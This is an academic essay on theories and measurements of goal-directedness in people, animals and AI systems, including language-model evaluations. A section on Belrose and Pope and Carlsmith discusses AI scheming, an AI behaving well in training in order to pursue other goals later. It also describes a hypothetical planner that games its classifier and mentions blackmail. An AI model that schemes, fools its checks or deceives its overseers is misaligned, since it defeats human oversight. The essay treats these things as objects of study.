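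Drives, acquired needs and instructions then activate codes for features that an action's result should have. Hunger might activate "edible" and "bring to mouth", and an experimenter's instruction might activate "left". Hommel calls these active codes *selection criteria*. Every event file that contains a matching code becomes more active, and the files compete until the one with the best match controls the movement. The person can also check the result against that file's codes for expected effects.

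Hommel gives the example of someone who is hungry and also wants company. Preparing a meal alone would satisfy the first criterion, going to the cinema with friends would satisfy the second, and inviting the friends to dinner would satisfy both, so the person chooses the dinner. The person does not first have to combine the two wishes into a single goal of holding a dinner. If the person became much hungrier before the friends could come, satisfying hunger would carry more weight, and the person might eat alone instead. In Hommel's theory, the competition between possible actions continues after a choice, which helps to explain how people correct errors and change course.

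Behaviour varies more when the criteria are less precise. If someone needs to grasp a cup quickly, with little effort and a high chance of success, the file for the right hand will match the criteria better than those for the left hand and the foot. If the person only needs to grasp something, all three files match about equally and the choice between them is random. General criteria thus produce the varied means that observers associate with goals.

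The theory needs a further assumption to explain persistence. Hunger keeps its criteria active until the person eats, but nothing in the body does this for a promise to finish a report. Hommel suggests that criteria to which a person is committed become part of how that person represents themselves. Because people perceive themselves all the time, those criteria would stay active. He proposes this instead of a "need for achievement", which he thinks would only rename the behaviour that a theory should explain. This part of the theory has less evidence than the claim that people anticipate the effects of their actions.

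GOALIATH is only partly a theory without goals. Its selection criteria are internal states that specify features of an outcome and help to select actions, so they meet the definition of goal representations, though each may specify only a fragment of the outcome. Hommel denies that these criteria form one coherent goal with its own place in the brain, or that they need a special format. For example, the code "edible" can belong to an event file and also serve as a criterion, and how active the code is determines whether it serves as one.

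This fits Castelfranchi's view that a goal is a representation used in a particular way. Changing only how active a code is could redirect the person without changing the event files. Some criteria would therefore pass the separability test even though they share codes with knowledge.

The theory explains how people switch between known actions better than it explains how they find new ones. Event files record what a person has done. Instructions can create further links between existing actions and stimuli, but Hommel calls it a mystery how people turn instructions into readiness to perform a task. If no event file leads to the desired result, the theory needs a world model, as Custers and Aarts's mechanism did.

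### The chess program and its queen

Daniel Dennett reports that the designer of one chess program criticised a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The description was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Yet none of the program's explicit representations meant "I should get my queen out early". Dennett, who judges such descriptions by how well they predict behaviour, saw nothing mysterious in this.

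Cummins (1986) asks in *Inexplicit Information* what in the program could produce the tendency. A general rule, such as one to move the highest-rated piece, might lead the program during play to construct the goal of moving the queen. The goal would then be explicit, even though nobody wrote it into the code. Cummins puts this case aside as uninteresting and describes others in which the program never represents such a goal.

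The tendency might come from the order in which the program considers moves. Suppose it considers the least valuable pieces first and the queen only if it finds no acceptable move with the others. Suppose also that its programmers chose a standard for acceptable moves that suits later stages of the game and favors aggressive moves. Few opening moves would be aggressive enough, so the program would turn to the queen too early.

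It might also come partly from the opponents. The program may use poor tactics for controlling the centre, which good players exploit until only the queen can protect its knights. Cummins compares this with directions to his house that list turns and landmarks. The directions lead there, but nobody could work out the address from them without following them through the streets or on a map.

The program may instead follow an instruction to bring out the queen early in the game. Cummins argues that carrying out a rule differs from representing it. A rubber band stretches when someone pulls it without representing a rule about stretching. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them, but it only executes the instruction about the queen.

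These mechanisms predict different behaviour in unfamiliar games. Against weak opponents, a program that brings its queen out only to protect its knights would keep the queen back, while a program following a direct instruction to bring it out early would still do so. The observer's description, that the program wants its queen out, fits both mechanisms.

The example shows that a system can have a stable tendency that nothing in it represents, but not that such a tendency can be flexible. A program that moves its queen early only because it reaches the queen too soon in a list of pieces would not move a pawn to free a blocked queen. If a program regularly did this in many different positions, the case for an explicit goal would be much stronger.

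### Belrose and Pope on goals in neural networks

Belrose and Pope (2024) extend the dispute to neural networks in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, a response to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue some other goal later. One argument for expecting scheming is that far more possible goals would lead an AI to scheme than would not, so training is likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reject such counting arguments in general. They add that counting goals would make most sense if a goal were a basic part of the network that explained the rest of its behaviour.

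They call this assumption *goal realism*. On this view, an AI has a "goal slot" and a separate engine for achieving whatever the slot contains, so changing the goal in the slot would immediately redirect the engine. They instead defend *goal reductionism*, on which a network learns many rules of thumb that different contexts activate, and people may find it convenient to summarise the resulting behaviour as pursuing a goal.

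Their main reason is that a separate goal representation would be inefficient. They say that training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from separate, reusable modules. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that a fully flexible system has to keep information that is irrelevant to its current goal in case another goal requires it, and has to forgo shortcuts that work for only one task. A network that specialises can discard that information and use those shortcuts.

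They also argue that knowing a system's explicit inner objective might be of little help in predicting what it will do. They imagine a hospital planner in which a language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates the chance that each will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If N is modest, the planner's behaviour depends heavily on which plans the language model tends to suggest. If N is enormous, the planner might choose a plan that fools the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They think the planner is unlikely to find creative ways to prevent lawsuits, such as blackmailing the hospital into cancelling all surgery.

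The planner shows how the label on an objective can mislead. It pursues low classifier scores, which differ from low lawsuit risk once the plans become strange enough. But it is a poor example of a system without a separable goal. If an engineer replaced the classifier with one that estimates cost, the planner would start choosing cheap operations without any change to the language model. The example shows that a separable objective doesn't guarantee sensible pursuit of the outcome people associate with it, but it doesn't settle whether flexible pursuit requires such an objective.

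Their last argument is about how precise a goal can be. Fodor pointed out that natural selection could not distinguish frogs that aim at flies from frogs that aim at small black dots, as long as most of the dots were flies. Belrose and Pope reply that the frog has no goal with such exact content, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to meet. The reply works for those situations, but in a pond full of black dots that are not flies, whether the frog eats depends on what it responds to. Concerns about AI systems are mostly about conditions that training did not cover, and Belrose and Pope concede that it is an open question which learned patterns will prevail in them.

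Carlsmith replied that explicit goals plainly help to explain some human behaviour. A person who buys a flight to New York because they want to go there represents that goal and how the flight will achieve it. He thought goal reductionism risked missing this. He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems had goals only in a thin sense, but he saw no reason to assume their goals would be thin if they came to reason strategically about explicit goals as people do.

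Another reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* on the Alignment Forum pointed out that some change to a human brain would presumably make its owner coherently pursue different goals. The commenter was not sure "goal slot" was the right description, but thought that anyone who denies that AI systems have inner goals should explain why their argument does not also apply to people. Belrose later described the attack on goal realism as "an argument in the alternative", meaning that the objection to counting arguments does not depend on it.

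The replies show that goals can reduce to something simpler and still have a physical basis that someone could find and change. Temperature, for example, is just the motion of molecules, but a thermostat still has a set point. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks contain anything similar, and researchers have found signs of planning inside some of them. Millidge's point about the resources required is harder to dismiss, though it applies best to a network that does one job.

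### What it costs to do without a goal variable

For an agent with many jobs, the costs look different. Imagine an agent on an open grid of 15 by 15 squares that can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. One way to program it is with a table that lists the right move for each combination of starting square and destination. The grid has 225 squares, so the table needs

225 × 225 = 50,625 entries

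The alternative is to store the destination as a variable with coordinates (a, b). If the agent is at (x, y), its distance from the destination in moves is

|x − a| + |y − b|

A single rule covers all 50,625 cases: make any move that reduces this distance, and stop when it reaches zero. The variable takes up 8 bits, enough to distinguish 256 squares, while the table takes up about 19 kilobytes at 3 bits per entry.

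A computer can easily store 19 kilobytes, but the table grows quickly. If the sides of the grid double to 30 squares, the table needs 810,000 entries, whereas the rule stays the same and the variable needs only 2 more bits. The difference is larger when the agent has to learn. If it fills in its table by trial and error, practice with one destination teaches it nothing about another. An agent that has learned the distance rule can go straight to a square it has never visited.

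If any one square may be blocked, a table for every combination of blocked square, start and destination needs 225 × 224 × 224 entries, or about 11.3 million. Obstacles can also make the distance rule fail. If an agent is directly west of its destination and the square between them is blocked, no move reduces the distance. Like the vehicle behind the glass, the agent must first move farther away. A map and a search would solve this, as they did for the courier. The agent can work outwards from the destination, marking each open square with the number of moves needed to reach the destination, and then keep moving to squares with lower numbers.

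These figures support the weak claim, because a goal variable saves so much storage and practice. As with the courier, the saving depends on having many destinations. Millidge's argument is strongest for an agent with one permanent destination, which needs only 225 entries. His argument weakens, and a reusable goal variable becomes more useful, as people train a network on more varied tasks.

The size of the table is not enough to establish the strong claim that flexible goal pursuit requires an internal goal representation. An agent with the complete table would make the same moves as an agent with the rule in all 50,625 cases, so success in those cases is possible without computing anything from a goal. The agent does need a signal to select the entries for the current destination, but that signal could simply switch between 225 separate routines. Many designs also fall between a full table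 and a single rule. A trained network might compress the table into general patterns without keeping the destination in any one place, and the arithmetic does not rule this out.

Braitenberg's vehicle is one of these intermediate designs. If someone moves the lamp to another square of an open floor, the vehicle goes there instead, so its two wires handle every combination of start and destination without a table or a stored goal. The lamp's light takes the place of a goal variable because it determines which way the vehicle turns. This works only while the target gives off a signal that the agent can detect. If someone switches off the lamp, the vehicle stops, whereas an agent that has stored the lamp's position can still drive there.

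## The view that a goal is whatever best predicts behaviour

The two preceding views disagree about what is inside a system that pursues an outcome. Daniel Dennett thinks people can attribute goals without resolving that disagreement. On his view, a system has a goal if people can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming it has that goal.

### The intentional stance

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. Someone who takes the *physical stance* uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical makeup, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot on a hot burner. Someone who takes the *design stance* assumes that the thing will work as its designer intended, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Someone who takes the *intentional stance* treats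 the thing as a rational agent. They work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and experience, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

Dennett imagines a prediction contest between a human and a Martian who knows enough physics to calculate the path of every particle. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer her telephone. Her replies show that the caller is coming home within the hour with the boss, and she asks the caller to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop outside and two people will get out with a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction only after calculating an enormous number of interactions, including how the car will avoid a crash by slowing down at a junction miles away. The human can ignore the traffic because the caller would probably get home even if the traffic were different.

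The Martian also misses a pattern in human behaviour. A stockbroker can order 500 shares with any of countless finger movements and sounds, and the market responds in the same way to all of them. Dennett regards this pattern as real, and as one that an observer can describe only in terms of beliefs and desires. People can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it predicts behaviour is an objective fact.

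For Dennett, researchers can attribute a goal to a system without first finding an internal representation of it. He reverses the usual order of explanation, so that researchers first find that the intentional stance works, and only then interpret some of the system's internal states as representations because of the part those states play in its behaviour. If neuroscientists never found a separate state for "getting home" in the caller's brain, the caller would still have had that goal.

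One objection is that anything could have a goal on this view. A lectern, for example, behaves exactly like a rational agent that wants to stay where it is. Dennett replies that the intentional stance gives no predictive power here, because everyone already knew that the lectern would do nothing. A thermostat is a less clear case. Treating it as wanting a warm room does predict its behaviour, but an engineer can predict this just as easily from the mechanism.

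*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition, that a goal should unify behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells, and physiologists are unlikely to find anything common to all these episodes that is absent from other behaviour. Saying "it wants food" is therefore more than shorthand for one mechanism. Romeo would meet this condition, but the thermostat fails it, and so does Braitenberg's vehicle, because two crossed wires account for every approach to the lamp. The condition therefore comes close to requiring flexibility, but it doesn't require an explicit goal.

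### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) was an early attempt to turn the choice of stance into a calculation. It calls a system a *device* if an observer can describe it better by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* if the observer can describe it better by a goal it pursues. A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why its path is a parabola. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo is an agent. It plays well even without searching ahead, and a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. Hubinger and colleagues would count this network as an optimiser only if they found a search inside it.

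The calculation uses Bayes' rule. Let A be the probability that a weighted mixture of agent descriptions gives to the observed actions, and D the probability from a mixture of device descriptions. If the observer starts out with no preference between the two, then:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Orseau and colleagues applied this to a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some mistakes. In the device descriptions, its next move depended only on its last move and what was in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The odds also strongly favoured an agent when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, because the route was hard to find and few simple reactions would have led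 there. When the triangle ran in circles, the odds were more than 100 million to 1 in favour of a device. A triangle that followed the walls was also classified as a device, because the rule "turn right at a wall" predicted its path better than any of the four goals.

These odds depend on which descriptions the observer includes. The only goals included were to reach a balloon, so a triangle that wanted to run in circles could not have been classed as an agent. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Describing it as an agent with a single fixed goal explained this worse than describing it as a device, but describing it as an agent that could change its goal explained it far better. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that, for any system with inputs and outputs, some goal will explain its behaviour. Deciding which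 systems are meaningfully goal-directed therefore requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple goals.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures how goal-directed a system is instead of the probability that the system is an agent. It expresses a candidate goal as a *utility function*, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. On this measure, a system is goal-directed with respect to a utility function to the extent that we can predict its decisions by assuming it is optimising that function.

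The hypothesis has to cover agents that pursue the goal badly as well as those that pursue it perfectly. For each average level of success that is possible, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy that is as random as it can be while still reaching that level. This is a *maximum entropy* policy, entropy being a measure of randomness, and it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and its level of success. They find which of these policies best predicts the system's choices and compare its predictions with random guessing:

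MEG(π) = max over q of E [ Σ ( log q(D | s) − log (1/n) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, and q ranges over the maximum entropy policies for the chosen utility function. Σ sums over the system's decisions. At each decision, D is the option the system takes, s is the information that directly influences the decision, and n is the number of options. E is the average over what happens when the system follows π.

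In their simplest example, a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at the left or right end, each equally likely. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes one way or the other. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability p, while the predicting policy does so with probability q. The quantity to maximise is then

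p ln q + (1 − p) ln (1 − q) + ln 2

The last term is there because random guessing gives each path a probability of ½, and −ln ½ = ln 2. The total is largest when q = p, which gives these scores in nats, the unit for natural logarithms:

- A mouse that chooses at random (p = 0.5) scores −ln 2 + ln 2 = 0.
- A mouse that always goes to the cheese (p = 1) scores 0 + ln 2 ≈ 0.69.
- A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time (p = 0.8) scores −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

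The score measures evidence. At 0.19 nats per choice, observing 24 choices would give, on average, evidence of about 100 to 1 for the best cheese-seeking policy over pure chance. Longer tasks allow higher scores because they involve more choices, so a score from a maze is not directly comparable with one from a corridor.

Being predictable is not enough for a high score. A mouse that always turns right is completely predictable, but it scores 0 for the goal of reaching the cheese because it finds the cheese only half the time. It would score 0.69 for the goal of reaching the right-hand end. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69 for the cheese goal, because its consistent failure is as unlikely to be accidental as the first mouse's consistent success at reaching the right-hand end. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score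 negative when behaviour does worse than chance.

If nobody knows what the goal might be, researchers can search a class of utility functions and use the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions of the measure on a small grid where an agent had to reach a corner without going over a cliff. When they made the target area larger, an agent that still acted optimally got a lower score for reaching it, because more policies now did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal. The search still gave a high score, because the agent always went to the nearest target squares, and the goal of reaching just those squares predicted its route better.

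A system's score depends heavily on which outcomes researchers choose to measure. Any system that always acts the same way in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think researchers would learn little from measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces. If researchers leave out the outcome that a system is really pursuing, its score can be misleadingly low.

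The score also describes behaviour only in the conditions tested. A mouse that follows anything yellow scores 0.69 for cheese as long as cheese is the only yellow thing around. The measure therefore cannot distinguish robust goal pursuit from goal-like behaviour unless researchers vary the conditions.

### Lacking a goal and lacking the ability to reach it

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures confuse goals with capabilities. Suppose one mouse badly wants the cheese but has a poor sense of smell, so it picks the right path only 60% of the time. Another mouse has an excellent sense of smell but little interest in cheese, and also goes to it 60% of the time. If the observer records only the cheese's location and where each mouse went, both mice score 0.02 nats.

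MacDermott and colleagues' measure can sometimes avoid this. If s records what the first mouse smelled instead of where the cheese was, and the mouse always followed the smell, the mouse gets the full 0.69. But this requires the observer to know what information the mouse had, and it doesn't help when the problem is working out what to do with that information.

Everitt and colleagues instead define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare three levels of performance:

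GD = (actual return − random return) / (achievable return − random return)

*Return* is the total reward an agent earns on a task, and each term is an average. The random return is what an agent earns by choosing actions at random. The achievable return is the most that an agent with the same relevant capabilities could earn. A score of 1 means the agent makes full use of its capabilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated what the agent can do.

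If return is the chance of getting the cheese, the formula gives the first mouse a score of (0.6 − 0.5) / (0.6 − 0.5) = 1, because 60% is the best it can manage. The second mouse could have succeeded every time, so it scores (0.6 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

### Language models stacking blocks

To apply the formula, Everitt and colleagues needed tasks whose parts they could test separately. They gave language models three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of the blocks. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The researchers told the model about the error in the instructions and said that repeated measurements would help.

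Averaging repeated measurements makes a model much less likely to put blocks in the wrong order. If one block is 9 cm high and another 8 cm, a model that measures each once will get the order wrong about one time in five. If it measures each nine times and takes the averages, it will get the order wrong less than one time in a hundred.

To find the achievable return, Everitt and colleagues first asked each model to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated the tower task by adding errors of that size to the true heights and choosing the two blocks that seemed tallest. The result was the tower the model could have built if it had measured as carefully as it did in the estimation task.

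In a second task, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. In a third task, it also had to build the towers, with a 20% chance that a random action would replace its own and a 20% chance that an irrelevant Wikipedia extract would appear. The last task combined all of this with unknown heights.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not make full use of their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task, and most then chose their blocks badly. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest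 to full goal-directedness.

The scores differed from plain performance. No model did the building task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly on it because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o scored lower because it built towers almost perfectly when someone else chose the design, but did no better than the others on the whole task. When Everitt and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", it did somewhat better, but still much worse than it could have.

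Everitt and colleagues also ran a direct test of persistence. A model had to build a tower from 15 blocks, but the tower fell when it reached a certain height, and the model could then give up or start again. Models with higher goal-directedness scores tended to rebuild more, except for the Gemini models. Three of the eight models were Gemini models, so the evidence for this pattern comes from at most five. Rebuilding is also weak evidence of flexibility, since a model can repeat the same steps without considering other methods. Everitt and colleagues raise a similar problem with counting measurements, because language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output.

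Inferring unwillingness from low scores depends on several assumptions. A model might measure well as a separate task but be unable to keep track of measuring, planning and building together, which would be a lack of ability. Everitt and colleagues checked that the length of the text was not to blame, and found from the logs that the models nearly always had the right general approach. But in three of the tasks they had to add a hint that the first arrangement a model thought of might not be the best. A model may also have a competing goal. If its training rewarded short answers, it may have stopped measuring because it was pursuing a short answer as well as a tall tower.

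### Later measurements

Language models have since become much more capable. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) found that the strongest models could produce valid plans several hundred steps long and beat specialised planning programs on difficult benchmarks. Greater ability raises the achievable return as well as the actual one, so it does not guarantee a higher score on Everitt and colleagues' measure.

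Some newer agents still stop early. *InnovatorBench* (2025) describes an agent that ended a training run that needed about 10 hours, although it had information that roughly 21 hours remained. *OdysseyArena* (2026) examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview and found that in 38 of them the model settled on a poor strategy without systematic testing. In 27 it also failed to use evidence it had already collected, which looks more like a problem of memory than of effort. Without separate tests of each ability, nobody can tell how many of these failures came from unwillingness.

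*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) offers some support for an explanation based on effort. Models that reported more motivation for a task tended to put more effort into it and do better. But this could also be because models report more motivation for tasks they are good at.

Persistence can also hinder a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill nets with sea animals and sometimes do better by switching nets. People tend to stick with a net for too long, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so to a similar degree. GPT-5 stuck with its nets even longer and filled fewer of them than people did, although it chose as well as they did once it switched. A test that counts every further attempt as a sign of goal-directedness would rate GPT-5's persistence highly, even though that persistence got in the way of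 the goal of filling nets.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the model GPT-OSS-20B move through small mazes to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a maze did not significantly change the model's performance. When the model needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. These runs are consistent with either a weak second goal of collecting keys or a habit of treating keys as useful.

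### Rajcic and Søgaard's case against objective measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and a different model could give a different score. They argue mostly from variations on MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example.

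In one variation, there is no cheese, so a mouse searching for it scores no better than one wandering about. In another, a stone that cannot move replaces the mouse. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it goes.

MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of 0 in all three cases, because no choice affects the utility. Rajcic and Søgaard object that 0 is also the highest possible score when there is no cheese, so every way of behaving counts as equally goal-directed. This objection is much weaker if the score measures evidence, as MacDermott and colleagues intend, because a corridor without cheese provides no evidence either way. But a hungry mouse searching an empty corridor still has a goal, just as Okasha's salmon does when it heads for a dried-up stream. To detect that goal, the observer would have to put cheese in the corridor on other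 occasions or measure a different outcome, such as how many likely hiding places the mouse visits.

Rajcic and Søgaard think that Everitt and colleagues' approach could in theory deal with the stone and the black hole, because it takes capability into account. But in these cases the achievable return equals the random return, so the formula divides zero by zero and gives no number. This result is sensible if it means that the task cannot test for the goal, but it leaves open whether the system has one.

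Their problem of granularity is harder. For every goal, a slightly more specific one fits the same behaviour. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or just something to eat. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Rajcic and Søgaard add that similar questions arise about substitutes, such as cream cheese, and about what counts as obtaining cheese.

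MacDermott and colleagues' measure can distinguish any two of these goals that predict different choices. If every trial uses cheddar, a mouse that always goes to it scores 0.69 for both "cheddar" and "any cheese". If the observer puts cheddar at one end of the corridor and brie at the other, a mouse that always chooses the cheddar still scores 0.69 for "cheddar" but scores 0 for "any cheese". Further trials can rule out more candidate goals, but never all of them. Everitt and colleagues avoid this problem by specifying the goal in the instructions, so their measure shows how fully a model pursues a given goal but can't be used to find an unknown one.

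In the last variation, two mice smell the same cheese and move at the same time. If they are competing, each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do, which depends on what the other expects it to do. A mouse that moves away from the cheese might be bluffing or have a poor sense of smell. Such cases can be analysed with game theory, but Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the calculations grow exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The calculations also require assumptions about whether the mice are cooperating and what each knows.

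Neither measure solves this problem in general. An observer can make it manageable by replacing one mouse with a mechanical one that follows a fixed rule and so counts as part of the environment. This would show how the real mouse behaves against a rival that follows that rule, but perhaps not against one that adapts. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend studying agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watching for features such as persistence, without first assuming that each agent has an internal goal.

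Their examples show that every score depends on choices about outcomes, alternatives and conditions. Once researchers have made those choices, the score is a matter of fact. A train's speed similarly depends on whether someone measures it from the platform or from another train, but the train has a definite speed relative to each. Two researchers who agree on the candidate goals and the tests should therefore get the same score for a mouse, but they would be wrong to report that score as the mouse's goal-directedness in general.

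### Where the three views part

Supporters of the strong claim say flexibility requires a separable goal, whereas others expect that the organisation of the whole system can be enough. Dennett treats this as an empirical question about machinery. He argues that the pattern in people's behaviour is beyond reasonable doubt, but that whether their brains contain a matching pattern is a separate question. He thinks they probably do in some form, because the number of situations a brain must handle grows explosively and an efficient system of representation is the only solution anyone has imagined in detail. His argument supports the weak claim better than the strong one, since such a system need not include a separable goal.

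The views also differ on whether a system's behaviour determines its goal, where "behaviour" means everything the system would do in any situation. The behaviour observed so far plainly does not determine the goal, and formal results also limit what observers can infer about goals from actions. The grid agent with a complete table moves exactly like the one with a destination variable, but someone who identifies a goal with an internal representation would say that only the agent with the variable has a goal. On Dennett's view, the two have the same goal if they would behave alike in every situation. He also accepts that two interpretations may sometimes predict a person's behaviour equally well, and that there is then no further fact about which is correct.

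Finally, the two views disagree about what internal evidence can show. On the representation view, such evidence could settle whether a system has a goal, and critics such as Hommel also ask for it. For Dennett, it can explain why the intentional stance works but cannot show that a system lacks a goal when the stance predicts its behaviour well. But nobody can test a system in every situation. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that understanding a network's internal algorithm might reveal which outcomes it would still pursue in new conditions. Arghal and colleagues add that a system with an unwanted goal might behave well whenever doing so served that goal.

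Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that internal evidence will settle the matter, and they criticise Xu and Rivera's attempt to detect goal-directedness with classifiers trained on networks' internal activity. Different systems may implement the same goal in different ways, and a goal may depend partly on the environment, as when a mouse that registers only "something yellow" is searching for cheese. Even a successful causal intervention would leave room for disagreement. If changing one internal state sent an agent to a new destination as predicted, supporters of the representation view would say the experimenter had found its goal, but Dennett could reply that the state counts as a goal representation only because it helps to predict behaviour.

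## Evidence from goal priming in people

If people store goals much as they store other concepts, a cue should be able to activate a goal they haven't decided to pursue. In goal-priming experiments, researchers test this by putting words about an outcome, such as success, into a task that seems to have another purpose. They then give everyone a second task and compare people who saw those words with people who saw neutral ones. Unlike the measures of goal-directedness inspired by Dennett, which score behaviour as it occurs, priming is an attempt to change something inside the person and observe the effect on behaviour.

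### Word puzzles, stop signals and interruptions

In *The automated will* (2001), Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues reported five experiments of this kind. In the first, 78 students searched for listed words in a grid of letters. One group's list included words such as "win" and "achieve", while the control group's list had only neutral words. Both groups then solved more puzzles, none of which contained achievement words. The students who had seen the achievement words found 26 words on average, and the control group found 21.5.

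Both groups practised on the same kind of puzzle, so practice can't explain the difference. Grammar might have explained it, because the achievement words were verbs and the neutral words were nouns. A later online experiment with 212 people used both verbs and nouns for each kind of prime and confirmed that the achievement content was responsible. In the second of the five experiments, words about cooperation made people more willing to replenish a resource they shared with others.

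The third experiment was designed to distinguish an active goal from a passing thought. After the word search, some students did another verbal task, while others read about a person who might or might not seem ambitious and gave their impression. Some students started at once and others after five minutes. If the prime had only brought the idea of achievement to mind, its influence on both tasks should have faded over the delay, whereas an unfulfilled goal should stay active or grow stronger. After the delay, the prime no longer affected the students' impressions, but its effect on their performance in the verbal task had grown.

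The last two experiments tested persistence. In one, students made words from a set of letters while a hidden camera recorded them, and the experimenter told them over an intercom when to stop. After the signal, 57% of the students who had seen achievement words kept working, compared with 22% of the control group. In the other, the experimenter interrupted the students during a word task and later let them choose between finishing it and rating cartoons, which was more fun. 66% of the primed students chose to return to the word task, compared with 32% of the control group.

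The stop-signal result is harder to explain away than the puzzle scores. In most priming experiments, the experimenter has already asked everyone to do well at the task, so both groups have a conscious goal and the prime may only make people try harder. Seitchik and Harkins (2014) found that the effects of a prime depended on how the experimenter defined the task and how participants consciously responded to the instructions. Following instructions can't explain why students kept working after the signal to stop, but they may still have been consciously trying to finish a word.

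### How unconscious the influence is

The students could see the words but supposedly didn't notice the words' influence on them. In the wider literature, primed participants generally do not attribute their behaviour to the prime, and they do not report pursuing the goal any more than control participants do.

Kihlstrom (2019), in *The motivational unconscious*, argues that this does not show that the process is automatic. Psychologists traditionally call a process automatic if a cue inevitably triggers it, it runs to completion once started, it takes little attention and it does not interfere with other mental work. Many priming researchers test for none of these features and infer automaticity because participants acted without being instructed to. But solving a word puzzle leaves people with spare attention, which they may use to think about doing well.

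Kihlstrom suggests setting automatic and deliberate motives against each other. For example, an experimenter could expose people to words about competition and ask them to cooperate. If they were more competitive than people who had seen neutral words, the difference would be hard to explain as a deliberate choice. He notes that researchers have used this method to study attitudes and stereotypes, but not automatic motives.

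If the achievement words made students consciously decide to try harder, the students would still have had a goal, though not an unconscious one.

### Adapting to a rule that changes without warning

Working longer at a task is evidence of persistence, but a person can persist by repeating one response. Hassin, Bargh and Zimerman (2009), in *Automatic and flexible*, therefore tested flexibility directly. They combined goal priming with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people match cards that differ in the colour, shape and number of their symbols. Participants aren't told the sorting rule and have to work it out from hearing whether each match was right. Once they reliably sort by one feature, such as colour, the rule changes to another without warning.

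People make perseverative errors when they keep sorting by colour after the rule changes. The test measures flexibility because the goal of placing the cards correctly stays the same while the method that used to achieve it stops working. A habit would push people towards the old rule, and the better they had learned it, the more errors they should make after the change. Hassin and colleagues reported that people primed with achievement made fewer perseverative errors.

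The second study used a variation of the Iowa Gambling Task. In the standard version, people draw cards from four decks, two with large wins but even larger losses and two with small wins and smaller losses. To do well, players have to give up the decks that look best at first. Achievement priming improved performance on this task too, and the two studies together are the most direct evidence that a primed goal can guide flexible behaviour.

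It is unclear how much the priming results show about goal representations. Healthy adults adapt to rule changes on the card test without any prime, so the prime can only have made them somewhat quicker. A simple program can adapt as well. Suppose it scores each of the three rules, always follows the one with the highest score, and subtracts points from that rule whenever the experimenter says "wrong". If colour has 5 points and the other rules have 0, the program abandons colour after three errors with a penalty of 2 points, and after two errors with a penalty of 3. The program doesn't represent the goal of placing cards correctly; it relies on the experimenter's feedback instead.

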